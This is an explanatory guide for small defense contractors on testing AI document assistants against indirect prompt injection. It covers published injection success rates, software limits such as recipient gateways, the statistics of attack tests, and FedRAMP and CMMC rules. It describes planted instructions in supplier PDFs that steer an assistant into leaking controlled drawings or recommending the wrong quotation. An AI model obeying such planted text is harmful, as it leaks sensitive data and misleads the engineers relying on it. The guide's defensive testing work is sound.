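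Two system cards from 2026 report results of prompt injection tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 24 July, covers Claude Opus 5, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes its figures. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra followed in September. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Anthropic's card | OpenAI's card |
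| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has different results in the two cards, probably because the developers used different sets of attacks. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from the competition's rounds in early 2026. The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra therefore aren't directly comparable, though each is a clear improvement on the same developer's earlier model.

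Part of OpenAI's progress comes from training models against GPT-Red, which learned to attack while a group of defending models learned to resist it. Nasr and colleagues had argued that training on a fixed set of attacks fails, and that only training against attacks optimized during the process had given image classifiers meaningful robustness. They added that this robustness covers only the kinds of attack used in training. Astra's results fit that warning. It resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's own indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. If the attackers' 0.21% success rate held elsewhere, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once in about 3% of cases, but the figure for Gray Swan's attacks was 8.5%.

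The setting can affect resistance to prompt injection as much as the model does. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 57.1% even with them. Safeguards cut the success rate per attempt for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The Decoder describes this near-immunity as applying to Anthropic's own software, so a contractor that connects the same model to its own search and email tools can't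 assume the same protection.

The attack success rate also depends on the quality of the attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 0.5% in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, where many participants were not experts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports higher rates from another Gray Swan benchmark, where a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time and ten attempts raised the figure to 33.6%.

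A contractor can use system cards to choose between models and decide which weaknesses to test first, but the cards do not describe the contractor's document assistant, which has its own system prompt, index and tools.

### What a test can verify about each defense

A test can only estimate how often trained resistance or a filter fails, and the estimate depends on the attacks the tester thought of. Ordinary software enforces limits on permissions or data flow regardless of what the model outputs, so the tester can read those rules and try to break them directly. David C recommends putting more effort into such limits than into keeping malicious text away from the model.

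| Defense | What a test can establish | Cost in usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained resistance | An estimated failure rate for this model version | Possible refusals of legitimate requests |
| Marking outside text as data | An estimated failure rate | Slightly longer prompts |
| Filter on incoming text | Estimated rates of missed attacks and false alarms | Blocks some legitimate documents |
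| Approval of each message by an engineer | That nothing leaves without approval; the engineer's error rate is an estimate | Time, and less attention as approvals pile up |
| Approved recipients only | That email to any other address is blocked | Engineers must write to new contacts themselves |
| No outside links or images in answers | That the display removes them | Engineers cannot click through to a supplier's page |
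| Fewer permissions while reading outside text | That the forbidden tools are unavailable | Some tasks become impossible |

OpenAI states, based on its own tests, that training against GPT-Red did not affect the models' normal capabilities or make them refuse legitimate requests by default. The contractor can check this with the 50 normal tasks, since a model that has become too cautious will fail some that the previous version completed.

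Instructions to a model may not reliably limit what it does. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user. In the simulated workplaces, the policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's overall rate barely changed, from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its data exfiltration rate went from 4.3% to 4.5%. A mail program that holds every message until an engineer presses a button does limit the model, because the model cannot skip that step.

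The strictest approach limits the assistant, while it reads someone's text, to that person's privileges. David C attributes the idea to a public exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the document assistant could not compare a supplier's quotation with a controlled drawing for an engineer, because the supplier has no right to see the drawing. The contractor could relax the rule by letting the assistant open the drawing but removing its access to email, browsing and shared folders for the rest of that conversation. The answer would appear only on the engineer's screen, without links or images, and the engineer would write any reply without the assistant.

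Information flow control is meant to preserve more of the assistant's usefulness. The software labels each piece of data with its origin and permitted recipients, then blocks any action that the labels don't allow. Microsoft has developed one such system, FIDES, to prevent indirect injection deterministically, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Someone has to keep the labels accurate, and the rules can block ordinary requests. For example, an assistant barred from taking email addresses from untrusted documents can't reply to the address on a new supplier's quotation.

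The tester can verify a limit the same way as the mail gateway, by attempting the forbidden action directly from the assistant's account. One attempt for each rule and route is usually enough, because the software applies the same rule every time. The tester should then repeat the clean runs with the limit in place to measure how many fewer tasks the assistant completes.

A gateway that enforces its limits perfectly will still deliver the drawing if the supplier who planted the instruction is an approved recipient. The company could approve recipients separately for each project, so that a supplier of fasteners can't receive drawings of a housing. Limits on outgoing data also don't prevent falsified answers, because a planted instruction can make the assistant recommend the wrong quotation without leaking any CUI. For that kind of failure, the contractor still depends on the model's resistance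 and the engineer's judgment.

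## How many tests are enough, and what does a pass mean?

If a tester makes 300 independent attacks on the document assistant and none succeeds, the true success rate may still be as high as about 1% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A company can therefore pass a fairly large test and still be likely to lose a drawing. How many tests it needs depends on how many tries an attacker will get and how much harm one success would do.

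### What a clean result proves

Let p be the probability that a single attack succeeds. The probability that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and 300 attacks, this is about 5%. A higher p would make a clean result even less likely, so the tester can rule out rates above 1% with 95% confidence. The exact upper bound is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

and for 30 tests or more, 3/n is a good approximation.

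The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. The 95% is not the probability that the assistant's rate is below 1%, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

An attacker who makes k independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The last two rows of the table use the leak rates from the earlier example, 2% with a strict text filter and 9% for the assistant as installed.

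| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 9% | 61% | Above 99.9% |

The 63% is a worst case. The true rate may be far below 1%, but 300 tests are too few to show that. An attacker may not need to send a hundred emails to get a hundred tries. If a supplier's PDF stays in the index, the assistant may read it every time an engineer asks about that supplier, and each reading is another chance for the planted instruction to work.

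### Intervals for results above zero

When some attacks succeed, the tester should report a range. The formula in most spreadsheets takes the observed share q and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n). It works badly for rare events, and for zero successes it gives a range of zero width, as if the test had proved the assistant perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

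The assistant as installed leaked in 27 of 300 runs, which gives an interval of 6.3% to 12.8%. With the strict filter, it leaked in 6 of 300, which gives an interval of 0.9% to 4.3%. The ranges don't overlap, so the filter almost certainly reduced leaks in this test. But the true rate with the filter could be twice the reported 2%, so a company that plans around 2% may be too optimistic.

### Why 300 runs are seldom 300 independent attempts

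A tester might write ten attack texts and run each one 30 times. If each text either always works or never works, the 29 repeats add nothing. The test is then effectively ten attempts, and if none succeeds, it only rules out success rates above 26%.

Repeating a test adds information when the model's answers vary from run to run. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the February 2026 announcement of a report called AI 800-3, separates variation between questions from a model's inconsistency on the same question. In one of its examples, a set of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about simple tables and a test of logical fallacies. Their answers to each table question were more consistent, but the table questions differed more from one another.

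The same distinction matters for attacks. Suppose two assistants both have a 10% attack success rate. Against the first, one attack text in ten always works and the others never do. Against the second, every text works one time in ten. An attacker who tries one text 100 times has a 10% chance of success against the first assistant and is almost certain to succeed against the second.

For this reason, applying the formula for k tries to an average can overstate the danger. In CAISI's test of five injection tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt on every task had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. Attacks on some tasks must therefore have failed nearly every time. The formula is more accurate on the Gray Swan benchmark, where 4.7% of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded.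 It predicts a 38% success rate for ten attempts, close to the measured 33.6%. But real attackers may change their text after each failure, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed.

Instead of relying on the formula, the tester can measure success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. For example, the tester could run each of 30 attacks 100 times and count the share of attacks that succeeded at least once. The same runs give the figure for ten attempts. If an attack worked in 3 of its 100 runs, a random ten of those runs would include at least one success 27% of the time. The model should run at its normal settings, because making its answers less random will hide some of the failures.

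If a tester can do only 300 runs, it is usually better to test more texts than to repeat each one more often. Suppose the average success rate is 10%, and half of the variance comes from differences between texts and half from the model's randomness. Running 300 texts once each gives a standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, of 1.7 percentage points. Running 30 texts ten times each gives 4.1 points. With repeated runs, the tester should calculate one success rate per text and treat the 30 rates as the sample.

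NIST also tried a generalized linear mixed model, a more elaborate method that a machine shop doesn't need, on results from 22 language models. The method estimates how difficult each question is and often gives narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

### What the bound leaves out

All these intervals apply to attacks like the ones in the test. NIST distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

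A contractor usually wants to make the more general claim, but even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, and attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those. US and British testers raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81% by using new attacks. In a test of 300 of the old attacks, an 11% result would have had an interval of 8% to 15%. Testing more of the old attacks would have narrowed that interval but still missed the 81% rate. CAISI lists "efficiently covering the enormous space of possible natural language attacks" among the unsolved problems of such evaluations.

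Official guidance gives little help with this problem. In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software runs a fixed set of test questions and scores the answers. The draft covers setting objectives, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST considers such tests particularly useful for organizations short of time, expertise or money, as most small contractors are, but acknowledges that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves adversarial probing, evaluations of agents and the interpretation of results out of its best-practice document, although it says that many of its practices also apply to agents. A contractor can use these documents for statistical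 methods but has to find attacks to test with elsewhere.

### Correcting for grader errors

With hundreds of runs, a program or a second language model usually decides which ones count as leaks, and it will make mistakes in both directions. If the tester knows how often, the correction is simple:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

Suppose the grader flags 50 of 1,000 runs, or 5%. In an earlier test on runs with known outcomes, it caught 90% of real leaks and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless runs. The corrected leak rate is (5% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 3.4%. This means about 34 runs had real leaks, of which the grader caught 31 and missed 3. The other 19 flags were false alarms.

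Missed leaks also weaken a clean result. If the grader flags nothing in 300 runs but catches only half of all leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate doubles from 1% to 2%.

A small company can read all 50 flagged runs by hand, which removes the false alarms. Finding the missed leaks is harder. If someone reads a random 100 of the 950 unflagged runs and finds no leak, the other unflagged runs could still contain more than 20 leaks. Making leaks easy to detect is more efficient, which is why the dummy drawings contain invented dimensions. The tester can then check the detection rate by deliberately sending out some of those dimensions, including in encoded form.

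Bugs in the test software can also make a pass misleading, because an attack that fails due to a bug looks the same as one the model resisted. CAISI's staff fixed bugs in AgentDojo's default scenarios before using them.

### Choosing a pass mark

The 110 requirements of CMMC Level 2 and their assessment objectives set no maximum attack success rate or minimum accuracy for a model. Requirement 3.12.1 lets the contractor decide what counts as effective for a particular safeguard. NIST's newest draft on AI testing, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also starts from the organization's own goals and describes a four-stage method for building a customized assessment. A contractor therefore has to derive its pass mark from the harm a failure would cause, and should do so before the test.

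The table shows how many tests a company needs to support a given claim with 95% confidence.

| Claim | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

If the document assistant leaks a drawing to a stranger, the company cannot get it back. Suppose the company decides that an attacker with 100 tries should have at most a 5% chance of getting a drawing. The success rate per attempt must then be below about 0.05%, and showing this takes some 5,800 independent attacks without a single leak. A computer could run them in a few days, but no small company can write 5,800 meaningfully different attacks, so testing the model alone cannot show that the assistant meets this limit.

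The company could set the pass mark for the whole system instead. If engineers approve each message and miss one malicious message in ten, attacks could succeed against the model itself ten times as often and the system would still meet the mark, so about 580 clean runs would be enough. This assumes that the engineers' mistakes are unrelated to the model's, which is probably false because a plausible request is likely to fool both. The tester should therefore test the model and the engineers together.

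If a mail gateway releases messages only to approved recipients, the pass mark for email to anyone else can be zero exceptions. That also fits requirement 3.1.3, which doesn't allow a small percentage of leaks. The company could then accept a looser mark, such as 5%, for failures that the gateway doesn't prevent but an engineer can correct, such as recommending the wrong quotation. A leak to an approved recipient who has no right to the drawing is as serious as any other leak and needs its own limit.

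**The parts inspector.** Suppose the company makes 5,000 brackets a year and 1% of them are cracked. A classifier that misses 10% of cracked brackets lets through five a year. That may be tolerable for a bracket that holds a cable tray, and a test on 29 cracked brackets without a miss would support the claim that the miss rate is below 10%. For a bracket that holds a seat, even a 1% miss rate, which lets through one cracked bracket every two years, may be too high. The company could add a second inspection with a dye that makes cracks visible. If the classifier misses 1% of cracked brackets and the dye reveals 95% of those, a cracked bracket gets through about once in 40 years.

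To show a 1% miss rate, the company needs 299 different cracked parts, and at its normal crack rate it would have to make about 30,000 brackets to get them. It can crack some on purpose, but artificial cracks may be easier to see than real ones. Photographing the same 30 parts ten times each doesn't help, for the same reason that repeating ten attack texts doesn't.

With a smaller sample, a classifier can appear to meet a limit that it actually fails. The classifier in the earlier example had to catch at least 95% of cracked parts and caught 98% on camera A. If that figure came from 100 cracked parts, the true miss rate could be as high as 6.2%, which is above the 5% limit. The company may still accept the classifier, but it cannot claim 95% confidence that the classifier meets the limit.

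A strict pass mark also rejects some good systems. If attacks on an assistant succeed at a true rate of 0.2%, well under a 1% limit, the assistant still fails a test that allows no successful attacks in 300 runs about 45% of the time. The company will then be tempted to retest, but an assistant with a true rate of 1% passes this test 5% of the time on one try and 22% of the time if it gets five. The plan should therefore state how many retests are allowed. After a repair, the tester also needs new attacks, because an assistant with a filter that blocks only the exact text that worked last time will pass the old test without being any safer.

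### Can testing ever show that a model is safe?

Tests can reveal faults but can't prove that none remain. This limit is more serious for a language model, because the attacker chooses the input and may need only one success. A skeptic could add that reporting a pass weakens security. A manager who sees 0 failures in 300 tests may give the assistant access to more files, and the company could have spent the testing money on restricting the assistant's permissions.

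No number of clean runs can show that the assistant is safe. Certified robustness does offer a proof for an image classifier, but it covers only small changes to the image. Some of a contractor's decisions, however, do not require such a proof.

One is whether to install a new version of the model. Suppose 27 of 300 attacks work on the old version and 15 on the new one. Comparing 9% with 5% is inconclusive, because chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. But if the tester ran the same attacks on both versions, they can look at just the attacks whose outcomes differed. If 14 worked only on the old version and 2 only on the new one, chance would produce such a lopsided split about once in 240 comparisons. The new version is then almost certainly better against these attacks. It may not be better against others, especially if the vendor trained it on public attacks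 like those in the test.

A test also gives evidence about how much effort an attack takes. If a tester who knows the system needed 20 minutes to extract a drawing from last year's assistant but fails after three days with this year's, an attacker of similar skill will probably need more time too. The company should record the hours, the number of tries and what the tester knew. This evidence goes out of date as attack tools improve. OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in far more scenarios than human attackers did, so software may soon do in a few minutes what takes a person three days.

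The best reply is to design the system to limit the damage. A rule that removes the assistant's access to email while it reads outside documents works even if the model follows every planted instruction. The skeptic's advice to spend on permissions first is sound. Tests of the model are most useful for the risks that remain.

### When to repeat the tests

The yearly check at Level 2 would continue under Revision 3 of SP 800-171. In April 2025 the department set the assessment frequency that NIST had left blank. According to a vendor's copy of the values, ComplianceForge's *NIST 800-171 R2 to R3 Transition Guide* (2025), contractors would have to assess their controls at least every 12 months, and also when there is a serious incident or a major change in risk.

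That value does not bind contractors yet. *DoD Publishes Organization-Defined Parameters for NIST SP 800-171 Rev. 3* (Nagel and Desai, 2025) explains that the department issued the values to prepare for Revision 3, while a class deviation from May 2024 keeps contractors on Revision 2. Training slides from DARPA (2026) confirm that Revision 3 is "not currently implemented" for CMMC.

The second half of the value is more useful for AI than the 12 months, because a model can change many times in a year. The DoD methodology for assessing contractors under SP 800-171 similarly anticipates an assessment every three years unless a factor such as a security-relevant change calls for a different frequency. CMMC reform may go further in this direction. Davies wants the framework to be more dynamic and less focused on point-in-time assessments, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after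 industry feedback* (2026).

A contractor can write its own triggers into its policy:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| New model version | All attacks and all normal tasks |
| New tool or permission | The threat model, then attacks that try to use the new tool |
| New data source, such as a shared folder for suppliers | Injection through that source, and the two-account permission test |
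| New system prompt or filter | All attacks, plus new ones written against the change |
| New camera, lamp or alloy | The inspector's results in that condition, for cracked and sound parts |
| Leak, near miss or newly published attack | A reproduction of the attack on the test copy |

The company should run these tests on the copy before it changes the live system. NIST lists impact analysis and separate test environments among the proposed controls in its draft overlay for predictive AI.

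A short weekly test can reveal changes that the provider has not announced, but it needs an alarm threshold. If the test contains 50 attacks and the normal success rate is 1%, at least one attack will succeed in about 40% of weeks, so an alarm at the first success would go off too often. An alarm at three successes would go off by chance in about 1.4% of weeks, or less than once a year. If an update raised the success rate to 10%, this alarm would have an 89% chance of going off in the first week. Staff should still investigate every successful attack, because the threshold only indicates when the model has probably changed and the full test is due.

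## What can a contractor test when someone else runs the model, and at what cost?

A contractor that rents its document assistant from a cloud provider can't inspect the model's parameters or training data. It can still test its own part of the system, including the files the assistant can open, the tools it can use and the ways a drawing could leave the system. For the rest, it relies on evidence from the provider. The federal approval that makes a cloud service acceptable for CUI is not evidence of how the model responds to prompt injection.

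### Who can test what

| Only the provider | Only the contractor | Both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that need the model's parameters | Which files each employee can reach through the assistant | Indirect prompt injection |
| Where the training data came from, and signs of poisoning | The system prompt that the contractor wrote | Each new model version |
| Separation between one customer's data and another's | Email, file search and other tools, and the limits on them | Filters on prompts and answers |
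| Flaws in the provider's servers | Whether engineers notice a wrong recipient | Whether the logs are good enough to reconstruct a leak |

Prompt injection belongs in the last column because the provider can run far more attacks than a machine shop could write, but it doesn't know that the shop has connected the assistant to a folder where suppliers save files.

A contractor can do much of what the provider's column lists by running an openly available model on its own server. *AI and Federal Data Management*, by Cahoon, Flynn and colleagues, describes how the University of Idaho does this with Vandalizer, a tool for analyzing documents. With its own copy, a contractor can run attacks that require the model's parameters and keep the same version for as long as it likes. However, Vandalizer lets users switch to a public model, an option that a contractor with CUI should remove. The paper also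 describes only CMMC Level 1, which doesn't cover CUI. A small company would have to secure and maintain the server itself, so renting a model may still be the better choice.

### The cloud rules for CUI

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews cloud services so federal agencies can share one set of security evidence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a Level 2 contractor may put CUI in a cloud service that FedRAMP has authorized at the Moderate baseline or higher, or one that meets equivalent requirements under department policy. The contractor's equipment that connects to the service stays in scope. The contractor's system security plan must also cover the requirements in the customer responsibility matrix, which divides duties between provider and customer.

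Equivalence is hard to achieve. According to Coalfire Federal, a December 2023 department memorandum requires the service to meet every Moderate control and to have a FedRAMP-recognized assessor check it. A SOC 2 audit report, which many software vendors offer, is not enough by itself. According to National Law Review's *Department of Defense Clarifies FedRAMP Equivalency Standard*, the provider must give the contractor its security plan, assessment plan, assessment report and plan for closing any gaps, and must close those gaps before the service qualifies. The contractor must confirm that the package meets the standard. The service must also comply with the latest baseline, according to Federal News Network's *DoD’s new memo puts stricter requirements on cloud providers*, so a vendor's old package may no longer be enough.

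An assistant needs its own authorization even if its vendor advertises that it runs on an authorized cloud, because the cloud's authorization covers only the hosting (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). A hosted prompt filter from another company also needs its own authorization if it processes CUI. If an outside company that isn't a cloud provider, such as a consultant who trains the parts inspector, handles CUI on its own equipment, the contractor's assessment also covers its services.

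The contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012 also requires the contractor to ensure that the cloud provider can report incidents, preserve evidence and give investigators access, according to AWS's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement*. For an AI assistant, the contractor should ask how long the provider keeps prompts and records of tool use. Deleting them quickly leaves less CUI on the provider's servers, but may make a leak impossible to reconstruct.

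In June 2026, FedRAMP replaced the term "authorization" with "certification" and "Moderate" with "Class C," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The audit firm Schellman cautions that the new classes differ in how often a provider must recheck its safeguards and are not a security rating. FedRAMP has said that a Class B service can be more secure than a Class D one. As of early June, the CMMC rule used the older terms. A contractor that finds only "Class C" in a vendor's documents should ask its contracting officer whether that meets the rule.

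In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a "FedRAMP 20x Moderate" authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, which lets other software use its models. FedRAMP 20x is a faster route to authorization that relies on security indicators and automated checks. It is unclear whether the defense department accepts it for CUI, and OpenAI's announcement discusses federal agencies rather than contractors. A contractor should get the answer in writing before uploading any CUI.

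### What FedRAMP leaves out

FedRAMP status is evidence about the safeguards around a model, such as access control and monitoring, but not about how often the model will follow instructions in a supplier's PDF. When FedRAMP (2025) chose which AI services to review first, its criteria included single sign-on, access roles, separation of customers' data and demand from at least five large agencies. None of the criteria concerned accuracy or resistance to attack. They only set the order of review and don't cover everything reviewers examine, but they suggest that model behavior was not a priority.

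The evidence can also be incomplete for ordinary safeguards. ProPublica found that FedRAMP authorized GCC High, Microsoft's cloud suite for sensitive government information, despite a "lack of confidence in assessing" its security. *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026) quotes ProPublica's account of a "buyer beware" notice to agencies that accompanied the authorization. Missing evidence does not prove that GCC High is insecure. According to Coalfire Federal, many prime contractors require it for export-controlled data, so a supplier may have to use it even if it doubts the review.

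FedRAMP's *Ongoing Agency Authorization* states that certification does not replace an agency's own monitoring. A defense contractor has the same reason to keep monitoring, even though it is not an agency.

### When to rely on a provider's test results

Under enhancement CA-2(3), an organization that relies on another body's assessment names that body and the system, and sets the requirements that the assessment must meet. For a test of a hosted model, four requirements are sensible:

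- **Same version:** The provider tested the model version that the contractor uses. OpenAI's government service offered GPT-5.5 in April, and a contractor still on that model could not rely on results for GPT-6 Astra.
- **Same configuration:** The tools, filters and settings match. OpenAI writes of "narrowing the gap between FedRAMP and commercial product experiences", which means that a test of the commercial product may not apply to the government one.
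- **Relevant attacks:** The test included indirect injections that tried to send data out, not only jailbreaks.
- **Disclosed method:** The report gives the number of attempts, the definition of success and how far the attackers adapted to the defenses. Such details affect the result, which is probably why two system cards gave different figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If a report fails any of these, the contractor can still use it to choose its own tests. Even a report that meets all four covers only the model and the provider's software, so the contractor still has to test the files and tools it connected.

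Another weakness of a system card as evidence under CA-2(3) is that the company selling the model usually wrote it. FedRAMP (2026) makes providers responsible for the accuracy and completeness of their certification packages, but this duty may not cover a system card outside the package.

*AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advises customers to review the provider's audit report for gaps that affect their own use, ask for evidence of model safety measures, and check that the provider's fixes work in their own setup. This is good advice, but a five-person company has little power to make a large AI developer answer. It may have to work with published documents and treat unanswered questions as risks.

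### Permission to test

The CMMC rule does not give a contractor the right to attack a provider's service. An injection test can look like a real attack, and a provider that detects the test might suspend the account that engineers use every day. The contractor should read the terms for its exact product, since terms may differ between the consumer, business and government versions. If the terms forbid attempts to get around safeguards, the contractor needs written permission. If one company sells the assistant and another supplies the model, the contractor may need permission from both.

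A request can fit on one page. It should list the accounts, dates, kinds of attack and maximum number of attempts, with a contact at each company. It should also state that the test uses dummy drawings and will not touch other customers' data or the provider's servers.

Some tests need little or no cooperation from the provider, such as the direct test of the mail gateway and the two-account permission test. For a milder injection test, the contractor can plant a harmless instruction, such as a request to end the summary with the word "marble", but should check that the terms allow even this. If "marble" appears, outside text can steer the model. This test does not measure the leak rate, because a model may follow a harmless instruction and refuse a harmful one.

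If the provider refuses permission to test the model, the contractor cannot show through its own testing that the model controls the flow of CUI, so it should enforce that control in software it can test.

### Independent assessors

CA-2(1) requires independent assessors. They may work for the same organization, but they should not have built the system or be responsible for running it. If a small organization has to use people in those roles, NIST's explanation of the control allows independent experts to review the results instead.

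Self-assessment under CMMC has no such requirement. For a third-party assessment, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a team of at least two certified assessors, and another from outside the team to check the quality of their work. No one who helped the company prepare for a CMMC assessment in the previous three years may take part. The team submits a result for every assessment objective, while a company that assesses itself submits an overall score.

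The person who set up an AI assistant may also choose the attacks, run them and decide whether a borderline email counts as a leak. Even an honest person will tend to test the weaknesses they already thought of when configuring it. The department can send its own assessors, whose findings override the contractor's, but the contractor can't count on such a visit to catch a poor test.

An outside assessor may not be able to judge an AI test either. The rule requires a certified assessor to have three years of cybersecurity experience, one year of assessment or audit experience and a recognized qualification. A team leader needs five years in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment. None of these requirements mentions AI. A separate organization trains and examines assessors, and it is unclear how much its courses and exams cover AI. Some assessors may know AI well, but their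 certification isn't evidence of it. The Cloud Security Alliance, by contrast, recommends that AI providers hire independent assessors with AI expertise.

A contractor can partly avoid the problem by giving the assessor evidence that doesn't require such expertise. Any competent assessor can read a mail log that shows the gateway blocking a dummy drawing, but judging whether 300 attacks were varied enough takes a specialist. The contractor could hire one for a few days. The test copy contains no CUI, so the specialist never has to see a controlled drawing, but they will learn about the company's defenses and should sign a confidentiality agreement.

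### The dispute over cost

When the department suspended third-party assessments, it cited Small Business Administration estimates, which MeriTalk reports as $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. MeriTalk also reports that Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company SmartCert, said at the November hearing that his company had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the outside assessor and any repairs. That is about a third of the estimate for a business that needs an outside assessment, and almost $40,000 per employee.

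The two official estimates differ by about $205,000. If the companies behind them are otherwise similar, a contractor without an outside assessor would still pay roughly two-thirds of the cost. Most of the cost would then come from securing the systems and documenting the work, which contractors must do anyway.

Critics also cite the remark by Davies, the department's chief information officer, that "compliance doesn't equal security". Her argument supports testing more often, but it doesn't explain why a company should be the only judge of its own work, since a self-assessment is also a point-in-time check. More than half of respondents to the department's request for comments favored a pause and some reform, she said, although people with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

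Supporters argue that the department needs a way to check whether contractors do what they claim. In its Federal Register overview of the 2024 rule, the department states that the assessments allow it to "verify the implementation of clear cybersecurity standards". The ILC Dover settlement, which involved allegations of inaccurate self-assessments, shows why the department might not want to take a company's word.

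Some contractors agree. MeriTalk reports that in a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, 75% of respondents saw value in Level 2 certification beyond eligibility for contracts, and 68.8% of that group (about half of all respondents) named independent validation as a reason. Redspin employs certified assessors, so it has an interest in the result. Only 23.3% of prime contractors in the survey were relaxing the third-party requirement for their suppliers, so some small companies will have to pay for an assessment despite the suspension.

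The value of CUI is harder to estimate in dollars. A stolen drawing may harm the military rather than the supplier, which gives the supplier less reason to spend money preventing the theft. Despite his complaint about cost, Lattie told the subcommittee that "the threat is real" and that lowering the requirements was not the answer.

The case for independent checks is strong where a leak would do serious harm, but it doesn't justify the same expense for every supplier with a few controlled drawings. These estimates cover CMMC as a whole, and none separates out the cost of testing AI.

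### A minimum for a small company

The following is a suggested minimum plan for a company with one hosted assistant and no security department. No CMMC rule sets this minimum, and some contracts may require more.

1. List what the assistant can read, which tools it can use and every way data can leave. Allow half a day.
2. Check the FedRAMP status of the exact product, the responsibility matrix, the model version and the terms on testing. Allow half a day.
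3. Turn off what engineers don't need, starting with automatic email and with outside links and images in answers. Limit any remaining email to approved recipients. Allow a day.
4. Try to break each limit directly, and run the two-account permission test. Allow half a day.
5. With the provider's permission, try 30 different planted instructions on a copy with dummy drawings, using every channel that outsiders can reach. Allow two days.
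6. Ask someone who did not set up the assistant to review the results. Allow half a day.

If an hour of staff time costs $100, these five days cost $4,000, or about 1% of the official estimate for self-assessment. The company should repeat steps 4 and 5 when the model or its tools change.

Thirty attacks will reveal only a serious weakness. If all of them fail, the true success rate could still be almost 10%, so the limits in step 3 protect the company more than the model does. A company that can't afford even this much testing can keep CUI out of the assistant and use it only for documents whose disclosure would do little harm.

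## How are scope, method and findings documented?

A contractor documents an AI test in a system security plan, an assessment plan, rules of engagement, test records, an assessment report and a plan of action. SP 800-171 requires only the system security plan and the plan of action by name. The contractor can use the other four to show that it carried out the yearly check under requirement 3.12.1 and what it found. A reader who wasn't present should be able to tell exactly which system the tester attacked and how.

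SP 800-53A, NIST's guide to assessing the controls in SP 800-53, uses the same three methods as SP 800-171A: examine, interview and test. For the document assistant, an assessor might examine the mail gateway's rules, interview an engineer about how they check a draft, and test by planting an instruction in a PDF.

SP 800-115, NIST's 2008 guide to technical security testing, covers how to plan, run and report a test. The CMMC rule incorporates it only for definitions, so contractors may follow it but don't have to. NIST didn't write it with language models in mind, so a tester has to add the details that make an AI result meaningful.

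Suppose the machine shop tests its document assistant in May. All dates, version numbers and results in this example are invented.

### The system security plan

The system security plan describes how the contractor meets each requirement, the system's operating environment, and its connections to other systems. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an assessor cannot complete a Level 2 assessment without an up-to-date plan.

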